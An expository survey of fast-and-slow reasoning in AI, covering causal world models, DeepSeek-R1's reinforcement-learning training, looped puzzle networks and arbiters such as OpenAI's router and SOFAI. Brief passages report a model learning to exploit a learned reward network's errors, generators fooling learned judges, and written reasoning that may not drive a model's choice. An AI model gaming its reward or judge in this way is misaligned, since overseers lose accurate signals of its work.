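Both theorems concern the agent's decisions, not its internal parts. An agent "contains" a model here if some procedure can reconstruct the model from the agent's policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. For example, if a taxi driver can name the best route between any two addresses under any combination of closures, someone could reconstruct the street map from those answers, even if the driver has never drawn one.

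Richens and colleagues state that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a plain policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. There is some evidence that networks use such models. Richens and Everitt point to a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution.

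A designer can therefore build an explicit causal model, or train one network on so many shifts that it has to learn an implicit one. Richens and colleagues think their result removes a major reason to avoid explicit models, because an agent has to learn a model either way, and an explicit one makes planning easier and can reduce the data needed. An implicit model is also awkward for the slow part to use, because a search needs a prediction at every step and recovering the model takes a long series of artificial goals.

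The theorems assume an agent that already performs well, so they can't be used to predict whether a causal model learned from limited data, with some causal links missing or wrong, will outperform an ordinary network that uses every available correlation.

### Causal predictors on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was a table of people or institutions from several *domains*, so the researchers could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

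For every task, the researchers sorted the features by causal role, using published research and in some cases advice from a medical practitioner. The diabetes data, for example, had 25 features, and the domains were the respondents' races. Four of the features were clear causes of diabetes: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included these four and others, such as obesity and diet, that diabetes may also affect. Six more, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. They trained many kinds of model on each group, and the main results cover about 42,000 models.

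Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the old domains and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than models with only the clear causes in all 16. In seven tasks, the models with only clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. In the move to a new domain, they lost significantly more accuracy than the all-feature models in seven tasks and less in only one, where they always predicted the most common answer. In all five tasks with features that were effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

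Methods designed to find causal structure did not help. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, causal training methods did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Three algorithms that look for causes in data usually returned none. When one of them did return something, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt also trained models on 500 random groups of features per task. Only a few, all in one task about students' answers, significantly beat the full set, and all of these left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a real cause.

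Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) studied the same puzzle in *When Shift Happens*. The conference version, *When Shifts Happen* (2026), gives the following accuracies in new domains for the same three groups of features.

| Method | Clear causes | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
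| Group DRO, which trains for the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM, a causal training method | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, a causal training method | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These figures are more favorable to causal reasoning than Nastl and Hardt's summary. With three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. Using only a strict list of causes still lowered XGBoost's score by seven points and increased its drop between old and new domains from 8.2 to 11.3 points. Both causal training methods were well behind.

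### Why the causes lost

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposed causes were not stable. For the three tasks with the largest gaps, they examined how much each feature's relationship to the target changed between domains. In the income data, this relationship changed a great deal for place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had counted as causes. It hardly changed for many of the non-causal features. In that case, a model that uses all the features gains extra signal at little risk.

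Machlanski and colleagues add a synthetic case with the opposite result. The target is *y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise, where *x* is the cause, **r** is a group of non-causal features, and *s* is 1 in training. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the non-causal part contributes another 1. The causal model has an average squared error of 2 whether *s* stays at 1 or flips to −1. The all-feature model's error is 1 if *s* stays at 1 but 5 if *s* flips, because the model then adds **b** · **r** instead of subtracting it.

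Reddy and colleagues argue that non-causal features can improve predictions when some causes are unrecorded. If a hidden variable affects both the features and the target, and its distribution differs between domains, the relationship between the features and the target changes even if every mechanism stays the same. For instance, states have different rules on who can get food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state but not in another. A non-causal feature can then help if it reflects the hidden variable. This explanation is compatible with the theory, which assumed that the model includes all the causes, but it is less helpful to designers because they rarely have all of them.

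The size of the shift also matters. Kostin and colleagues give an example that can be worked out by hand. An illness has two causes and two symptoms, and every unobserved influence has a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom shift by *t*, while the other symptom behaves as before. The table shows the average squared error of three models trained on the old population.

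| Shift *t* | All four features | Both causes and the stable symptom | Both causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The full set performs best until the shift *t* reaches about 1.2, and the causes alone outperform it only when *t* reaches about 2.4. Nastl and Hardt's results are what one would expect if most shifts in their tables were small. Under a large shift, the best model uses a symptom as well as the causes, so restricting a model to causes discards information it could safely use.

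A designer cannot know *t* in advance, but can use a few labelled cases from the new setting to choose which model to trust. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number required is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors, and that no method can reliably succeed with fewer. Large shifts create large differences, so they need few cases. In this example, eight cases worked clearly better than four for medium-sized shifts. On real gene-expression data, however, a standard test for causal features accepted no group of features, so Kostin and colleagues had to consider all 512 possible groups.

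Causal predictors have fewer published successes. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a model with causal constraints did worse on familiar data but better when the correlations between the features changed. *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications using Multidata Causal Discovery* (2023) found that causally chosen features gave the best forecasts of wind speed in unseen western Pacific cyclones, especially with fewer than 100 features. Those storms came from the same ocean as the training storms, so the gain may come from less overfitting rather than robustness to changed conditions.

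All of these tests measure prediction after somebody else has changed the world. A planner also needs to predict the effects of its own actions, and a correlation can mislead it about those even without any distribution shift, as in the silent radio example. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore a good reason not to restrict the fast part to causal inputs. They are weaker evidence about whether the slow part should search a causal model, because their experiments did not involve that kind of search.

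### Finding the variables in images

The tables in these tests came with named columns, but a robot gets camera images and has to find the variables itself. Researchers call this problem *causal representation learning*. Training a network to predict the next image does not automatically solve it. For example, the encoder discussed earlier represented the room but left out the robot's arm.

Progress is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the true causal variables behind an ordinary video. *CausalVerse* (2025) avoids this problem by using realistic simulations, in which the program that draws a scene also records its variables. The benchmark contains 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from 24 scenes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) used two of these scenes, a ball on a slope with 7 variables and a robot scene with 57, to compare causal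 methods with ordinary ones.

Some small problems now have exact solutions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a method that learned from 10,000 computer-generated pictures of balls and a seesaw. Two yes/no variables affect a third, the position of a ball on the seesaw, and that position determines whether a hidden ball comes into view. From 256 on/off values per picture, the method recovered all four variables and every causal arrow between them. The researchers had specified in advance that there were four variables with two values each.

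The shape of this graph also helped. Two independent causes of a shared effect are unrelated overall but become related once the effect is known, and this pattern is enough to orient the arrows without any intervention. Rain and an umbrella show no such pattern, so a machine that sees only those two has to change one and watch the other to learn which way the arrow points. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) takes that approach with images.

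## Letting one language model do the slow reasoning

A robot has to find causal variables in camera images, but a language model gets many of them from its training text, where people had already named bridges, traffic and rain. In 2026 the most widely used slow part is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The same model is the fast part when it answers at once.

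### Training on answers that a program can check

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describe in detail how they made such a model. They started with a large model that had only learned to continue text. They prompted it to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, without specifying how to reason. A program then compared each mathematical answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for following the format, but none for the reasoning itself.

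Each training step worked as follows.

1. The model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions.
2. The program gave every output a reward *r*.
3. Within each group of 16, the program computed each output's *advantage*, (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training made outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap limited how much one update could gain by changing an output's probability, and a small penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

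Suppose two of the 16 outputs are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right output has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the training did not reward length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

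This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese, and its output was hard to read. To make the released model, R1, the team started again from the original model, which had only been trained to continue text, and first trained it on a small set of readable, conversational examples. This early version scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Further rounds of training raised the score to 79.8% and made the model better at following instructions.

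The method needs a reliable checker, and no program can check an essay. For general requests, the team trained another network to predict which answers people would prefer. They found that long training against this network could teach the model to exploit the network's errors, so they used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A planner that searches a faulty world model can exploit that model's errors in the same way.

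### More effort and more attempts

R1 writes less for simple questions and more for hard ones, though Guo and colleagues still saw it overthink easy ones. Developers can also control how much a model reasons. Rae (2025), in *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, described the thinking stage in Google's Gemini models as an adjustable loop of computation before the final answer, which gives finer control over cost. The parameters stay the same at every setting, so a single model can give either a quick answer or a considered one. An arbiter still has to choose the setting for each case.

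A designer can also use the extra computation to make several attempts at the same question. When Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each AIME question repeatedly and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right on 40% of attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will usually win. But if the model makes the same mistake on 50% of attempts, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

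When a program can check each attempt, the model only needs to succeed once. If a model solves a programming problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes the tests is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

### What the written steps do

An ordinary language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. It also keeps nothing between calls, which is why the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such models memory-less functions. Anything a later step needs must therefore be in the text.

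Writing therefore extends the model's working memory. To solve Kahneman's 17 × 24, a model can spend separate computation on each partial product, write both down, then read them back and add them. A person doing this mentally has to remember the first product while working out the second, but R1-Zero had room to write tens of thousands of tokens.

Writing also lets the model backtrack. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that a single wrong token can ruin an answer that a model writes without intermediate steps. The model cannot delete the token, but if it has room, it can write that a step was wrong and start again from an earlier line. Guo and colleagues give an example in which an early version of R1-Zero was solving √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squared both sides twice, reached an equation in *x*⁴, wrote "wait" and went back to the original equation. They noticed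 a sudden increase in the model's use of "wait" during training.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that a model can already carry out the reasoning steps before this kind of training, which mostly teaches it when to use them. This fits the training method, which can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces some of the time. But small changes can add up over thousands of updates, and the trained model may regularly combine familiar steps into long solutions that the original would almost never have written.

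### Is it System 1 or System 2?

Yann LeCun does not count any of this as System 2. In *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, he divides AI agents into two kinds. System 1 agents map a state to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and he puts agents built on language models in this group. System 2 agents use a world model to predict the effects of their actions and search for actions that accomplish the task. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds the second kind, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction.

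Others draw the line between System 1 and System 2 differently. Lee (2026), in *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*, reports that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, sees the field moving from System 1 towards System 2 as language models turn into reasoning models. Chi called this shift AI's next milestone, which is a weaker claim than saying that today's models have already reached System 2. Roitman goes further and counts all large language models as System 2.

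If the commuter asks a reasoning model for a way home while the bridge is closed, the model might write that Mill Lane would take 14 minutes and the ring road 19, and then recommend Mill Lane. Both estimates describe the effects of actions not yet taken, and comparing them is a small search. LeCun's "no way" is therefore too strong as a description of what these models can write.

LeCun has a better case that writing out predictions doesn't guarantee that the choice depends on them. In his design, the planner scores every option with the world model, so its choice has to depend on the predictions. In a reasoning model, the same network writes both the prediction and the choice, and nothing forces the choice to follow from the prediction. The network might favour Mill Lane because similar routes are common in its training text, and produce the 14-minute estimate to match.

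A language model's slow reasoning is model-based if its intermediate steps work out consequences and its choice depends on them. The phrase "maps a state to an action" doesn't settle this, because it fits almost any machine, including AlphaZero, which chooses moves by looking ahead. Written steps supply the working memory that Evans and Stanovich require of deliberate thinking, so the disagreement is about their other requirement, simulation.

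How well this works also depends on the task. LeCun's slides list writing code and winning the International Mathematical Olympiad as things AI can do, and contrast them with clearing a dinner table or learning to drive in 20 hours. In mathematics, a model can write a consequence down exactly and often check it. A robot has to use camera images to predict slipping and friction, which are hard to put into words.

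An agent can also sometimes try an action instead of imagining its outcome. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that loops through reasoning, acting and observing the result. If the action is running a test on some code, trying it is easy and more reliable than predicting the outcome. Trying is a poor substitute for prediction if the action is driving onto a bridge that may be closed.

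### Looking for a world model inside the network

Researchers have tried to settle the question by examining what networks represent internally. The Othello network mentioned earlier built a representation of the board and used it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a less encouraging case. Networks trained on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City made nearly flawless predictions, but the map implied by their internal state was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. Good directions on ordinary trips are thus weak evidence of a good map, and a change such as a closed bridge would expose a bad one.

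Both experiments used networks trained on one kind of sequence. They leave open whether a reasoning model trained on a large share of the world's text has a coherent map, and whether it uses that map when it writes a plan.

A *probe* is a small model that tries to read a fact, such as whether a maze path is valid, from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that fact. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) used probes on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, a small network that solves puzzles. The probes could read facts such as whether a Sudoku rule was broken with about 90% accuracy. But erasing the directions of activity that the probes relied on hurt the network's performance no more than erasing random directions. So a probe that finds a street map in a network does not show that the network plans with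 it.

Designers can run the same kind of test on written reasoning, which is easier to edit than internal activity. For example, they could change the estimate for Mill Lane from 14 minutes to 40 partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If it still recommends Mill Lane, the choice probably did not depend on the written estimate, unless the model could detect the error some other way.

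### Thinking longer without words

Words are a slow medium for some problems, and a few research groups have built networks that repeat their computation internally.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a network to judge answers instead of producing them. It takes an input *x* and a candidate answer *ŷ* and returns a single number, the *energy* *E*(*x*, *ŷ*), which is low when the two fit together. To answer, the machine starts from a random candidate and repeatedly moves it downhill:

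*ŷ* ← *ŷ* − α · ∂*E*/∂*ŷ*

Here α is the step size. If the energy were (*ŷ* − 3)² and α were 0.25, a candidate starting at 0 would move to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63 on its way to 3. In a language model, the candidate is a set of probabilities, one for each possible next token. The model can take more steps on a hard token than on an easy one, or start from several random points and keep the answer with the lowest energy.

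Gladstone and colleagues measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Extra computation improved the perplexity of their energy-based models by up to 29% on unfamiliar text, with larger gains on text less like the training data. An ordinary transformer (the standard network design for language models) has no way to use more computation on a single token. On its training text, an energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary one (33.4 against 31.4). It did better on school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6), but slightly worse on a reading test.

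The team trained these small models from scratch, and they were too weak for accuracy on the reasoning tests to be informative. The team also reports that the energy-based models improve up to 35% faster than ordinary transformers as training data grow. But a companion blog post, also called *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, says that at the sizes tested they were still behind ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters or the same computation, so their advantage at large scale is an extrapolation.

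HRM, the network that Rodrigues and Kang probed, looks more like a two-system design. Its 27 million parameters are split between a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state twice for each update of the slow module, and this process can repeat up to 16 times before the network gives its final answer. In 2025 its developers reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most large language models scored lower at the time.

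ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, and an ordinary transformer of the same size, used in place of the two modules, scored within about five points of that. The outer loop, which feeds the network's state back in for another round, mattered far more. Allowing one extra round in training added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Much of the benefit came during training, since a network trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher even when it could use only one round at test time.

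Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network for both roles. It keeps two states, the current answer and a scratchpad that works somewhat like a chain of written steps. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The shared network solved 87.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82.4% for a version with separate fast and slow networks and twice as many parameters.

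Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, later retrained these models on the same data and compared them with a non-looping network and their own 13.6-million-parameter looping model. In the arithmetic task, the network receives numbers and a result and must fill in the missing operators.

| Share solved | No loop | HRM | TRM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model |
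|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mazes | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Arithmetic, familiar range of results | 78.5% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Arithmetic, results outside that range | 7.5% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 71.2% |

Looping helped much more on Sudoku and mazes than on ARC. Separate fast and slow modules did slightly better than a shared one on Sudoku, slightly worse on mazes, and about the same on arithmetic. Rodrigues and Kang found that a looping transformer with a single state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku. In HRM, the slow state held the developing solution for Sudoku, but the fast state carried most of the path for mazes, so the division of labour between them changed with the task.

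More loops do not always help. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a review of looped networks, concludes that the gains from looping depend on stable updates and on useful training signals at intermediate steps. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added a third, intermediate state and saw no consistent benefit, but they trained on a single graphics processor and their models solved almost nothing, so the test shows little either way. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one blank cell. Its answers often became correct suddenly, in a single step, which they compare to guessing.

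The ARC scores need a large qualification, because HRM and TRM don't see a puzzle's example pairs when they answer. They train on those examples beforehand and store what they learn under an identification number for each puzzle. TRM does most of its slow work on these puzzles during training. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced a trained TRM's identification numbers with blank or random ones, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They also found that voting among 1,000 answers per puzzle accounted for nearly 11 of the 40 percentage points, and that the first step of the loop already reached 94% of the final accuracy.

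Language models have since overtaken the tiny networks on ARC. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where TRM had scored 8%. On ARC-AGI-1, Opus cost $1.88 per puzzle, while ARC Prize's run of HRM scored 32% at $1.48 per puzzle, including training.

### One network or two

Designers often combine repeated computation with separate parameters for the fast and slow roles. In the recursive models, repetition can help a great deal, but separate parameters have brought no consistent gain. One network is therefore a sensible default when problems come as text or symbols, the user can wait a few seconds, and a program can check answers during training. The fast and slow modes then use the same learned knowledge, and the amount of reasoning can be adjusted.

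Using a language model for the slow reasoning can take too long or cost too much. A robot controller that has five milliseconds per movement cannot wait for a language model to write a paragraph, and a small specialised model may make a routine decision for a hundredth of the price. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a language model could instead call a tiny looping network as a tool for narrow problems such as Sudoku. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model with 27 billion parameters, solved none of the Sudoku puzzles or mazes.

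A separate world model is worth building when a wrong prediction could hurt someone, because the designer can log what the model predicted for each action, compare it with what happened, and correct the model without retraining the policy. The predictions in a reasoning model's text may not have influenced its choice of action.

Separating the checker from the generator also helps, because a model that reviews its own work can repeat its own mistake. But Gladstone and colleagues note that when one network generates answers and another judges them, the generator can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Guo and colleagues avoided learned judges for mathematics and code for this reason. Where the task allows it, the best checker is a program whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is, such as a test suite for code or, for the commuter, a live feed of road closures.

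## Deciding when to think slowly

In a system with a fast part and a slow part, the arbiter decides when the slow part runs. Running it too often wastes time and money, and running it too rarely lets the fast part's mistakes through.

### The break-even point

A system should think slowly when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for the extra computation. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, slow thinking carries a penalty of 1, and the slow part is right 90% of the time. Calling the slow part is then worth 10 × 0.90 − 1 = 8 on average. If the fast part's chance of being right is *p*, keeping its answer is worth 10*p* on average, so the system should call the slow part when *p* is below 0.80.

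In general, the threshold is *q* − *c*/*v*, where *q* is the slow part's accuracy, *c* is the cost of calling it and *v* is the value of a correct answer.

| Value of a correct answer | Cost of slow thinking | Slow part's accuracy | Call the slow part when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The last row matters because the slow part's accuracy also varies from case to case. Suppose the fast part has a 30% chance of being right on one question and the slow part has a 35% chance. Slow thinking gains 0.5 there, less than the penalty of 1 for using it. On a second question the chances are 70% and 95%, so slow thinking gains 2.5. An arbiter that can make only one slow call and looks only at the fast part's confidence would use the call on the first question, even though the second gains more.

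### How rats choose between habit and planning

Animals must also decide when to think slowly. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes a rule that explains many experiments on rats. In a typical one, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, for example by pairing them with illness, and watch whether the rats still press the lever. They deliver no pellets during this test, so the rats cannot learn anything new from it. Moderately trained rats press much less than before, while extensively trained rats keep pressing.

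Daw and colleagues explain this with two controllers. The model-based controller searches a tree of possible actions and their results, and finds that pressing leads to a pellet and that pellets are now worth little. The model-free controller stores, or *caches*, a single number for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow. Spoiling the pellets leaves this number unchanged because it contains no information about what the reward is. Damage to one brain area leaves even heavily trained rats sensitive to the change, and damage to certain other areas makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it. The two controllers therefore seem to be partly separate, and the brain needs a way to choose between them.

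In the proposed rule, each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the rat acts on the more certain estimate. If tree search values a lever press at 0.4 with a variance of 0.01, and the cache values it at 0.9 with a variance of 0.02, the rat uses 0.4. Tree search becomes certain sooner because one observation immediately affects its estimates for every earlier action, while the cache updates those estimates one step at a time. But each step of a search adds some error, so after long training the cache is more certain about pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food. Tree search remains more certain about going to the tray, which is one step away. It also remains more certain when the rats have two actions and two foods to learn about, because they have less experience with each. Simulations of the rule reproduced these patterns, although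 Daw and colleagues consider the evidence about the tray less persuasive.

This rule has no explicit penalty for thinking, which counts against tree search only through the errors it adds. It also separates ignorance from chance. If a controller has an exact estimate that a lever pays out half the time, it has no uncertainty about the lever's value, and more thinking would not help. When a machine's fast part gives an answer a probability of 0.5, the arbiter cannot distinguish, from that probability alone, between a random outcome and a lack of knowledge that the slow part could supply.

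### Triggers based on confidence or progress

The simplest way for a machine to decide when to think slowly is to call the slow system whenever the fast system's confidence falls below a threshold. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) describes an agent called ReDAct, in which a small language model acts but passes a step to a larger model when its own uncertainty is too high. Passing on about 15% of the steps was enough to match the larger model on two sets of simulated tasks.

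An arbiter can also watch whether the fast part is getting anywhere. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SWIFTSAGE*, built an agent for ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which agents carry out experiments such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity. The fast module is a 770-million-parameter language model trained to imitate successful runs. The slow module asks GPT-4 to plan the next subgoal and turn it into a list of about five actions. The agent switches to the slow module in any of four situations:

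- five steps in a row have earned no reward;
- the fast module proposes an action that is impossible in the current situation;
- the next action is critical, such as giving the final answer;
- something unexpected happens, such as a stove turning out to be broken.

When it has carried out the list, it goes back to the fast module.

Across 30 types of task, this agent scored 84.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 49.2 for the fast module alone. Three agents that consulted GPT-4 at every step scored between 33.8 and 45.3 and used 1,856 to 2,983 tokens per action, compared with 757 for the combined agent. Some of the gain probably comes from planning several actions at once, which the three agents did not do, so the scores do not measure the effect of the switching rules alone. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, for example by asking the agent to boil tin instead of water. Lin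 and colleagues report that the fast module often failed in unseen situations and repeated useless actions after something went wrong, problems the first and last rules are meant to catch.

Rules that trigger slow thinking when progress stalls need a signal of progress. ScienceWorld provides one by awarding points for intermediate steps, but many real tasks give no feedback until the end. These rules also react late, so a commuter whose arbiter uses one will start thinking at the barrier rather than earlier, at the petrol station.

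Robot designs such as Helix and GR00T N1 run the large network at a fixed rate, so they don't have to decide when to use it. This makes the amount of computation predictable, and misplaced confidence cannot stop the large network from running. But the network runs as often for an empty table as for a crowded kitchen, and if it needs ten seconds per answer, it cannot keep up with a fast-changing scene whatever rate is chosen.

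### OpenAI's router

A *router* is an arbiter that chooses a model before any model has answered. This avoids running the fast model on hard questions, but the router has to judge difficulty from the question alone. OpenAI launched a learned router with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when users switched models themselves.

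Users complained almost at once. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reported that some found the routing opaque and suspected OpenAI of sending costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

The router increased the use of slow thinking. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. But in December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an unnamed source says the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said free and Go users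 preferred the standard chat. These users could still choose a reasoning model by hand.

Paying subscribers kept the feature. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 notice announcing its move to a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 offered reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High.

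The withdrawal suggests that users minded waiting more than OpenAI had assumed. In the break-even example, raising the cost from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60. The withdrawal does not show that the router misjudged which questions were hard. When the system thinks slowly, the user waits and OpenAI pays for the computation, but the user may not recognise the better answer as better. A router trained partly on users' preferences may therefore learn to save time on questions where a quick wrong answer looks fine.

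The threshold for slow reasoning also has to change when the fast part improves. For a while, OpenAI used the router to send conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, the *Model Release Notes* reported that an updated fast model now did as well on these conversations, and the router began sending them to that model instead.

### SOFAI's separate module

Several of Booch's collaborators on *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* later built SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), in which the arbiter is a *metacognitive* module, one that reasons about the system's own thinking. The module is separate from the solvers, so a designer can add or remove a solver without changing the others. A fast solver always answers first and reports its confidence. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes the two phases that follow. The module first checks quickly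 whether the fast answer is good enough. If that check is inconclusive, the module compares the expected gain from the slow solver with the resources it would use.

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on finding a path through a grid. Each move loses 4 points, breaking a constraint loses 50 and reaching the goal earns 10. A move goes to the wrong cell 10% of the time. The fast solver picks the move that has led to the best results so far, with some chance of picking at random. For each move, the module does the following.

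1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the solver's stated confidence or to the share of its past moves that broke no constraint, whichever is lower.
2. It accepts the fast move if trust is above a *risk aversion* setting and the path so far has earned about as much as usual.
3. Otherwise it works out the cost of slow thinking as the time the slow solver needs divided by the time left. If there is not enough time, it accepts the fast move.
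4. It calls the slow solver if the expected gain is at least the cost minus a correction. Occasionally it ignores this comparison and picks a solver at random.

Suppose the slow solver needs 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds remain, so it would use 0.1 of the remaining time. An expected gain of 0.05, on a comparable scale, is too small to justify running it. The module adds a correction to the expected gain, which it learns through *reflection*. After every 25 paths, it recomputes some recent ones with the slow solver alone, and raises the correction if the slow solver would have done better. A correction of 0.06 would be enough to change the decision here.

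The main experiment used ten random grids, each with 18 constrained cells and four constrained moves, and 500 paths per grid. A second experiment, on a faster computer, had three constrained moves. The table gives the averages for runs in which the fast solver moved at random a quarter of the time.

| | Reward, four constrained moves | Time | Reward, three constrained moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
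| Fast solver alone | −453 | 1.3 ms | −424 | 1.7 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 236 ms | −40 | 63 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 70 ms | −104 | 27 ms |

In the main experiment, SOFAI got a higher reward than either solver alone and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. Its paths averaged 9.4 moves, compared with 11.5 for the slow solver. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, SOFAI mostly used the slow solver and did about as well as the slow solver alone, with a reward of −213.

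In the second experiment, the slow solver alone earned much more reward than SOFAI. SOFAI matched it only when its fast solver never moved at random, earning −38 against −40. The evidence that SOFAI saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that the combination makes better decisions than its parts. The results also varied widely from path to path, with standard deviations larger than most of the averages.

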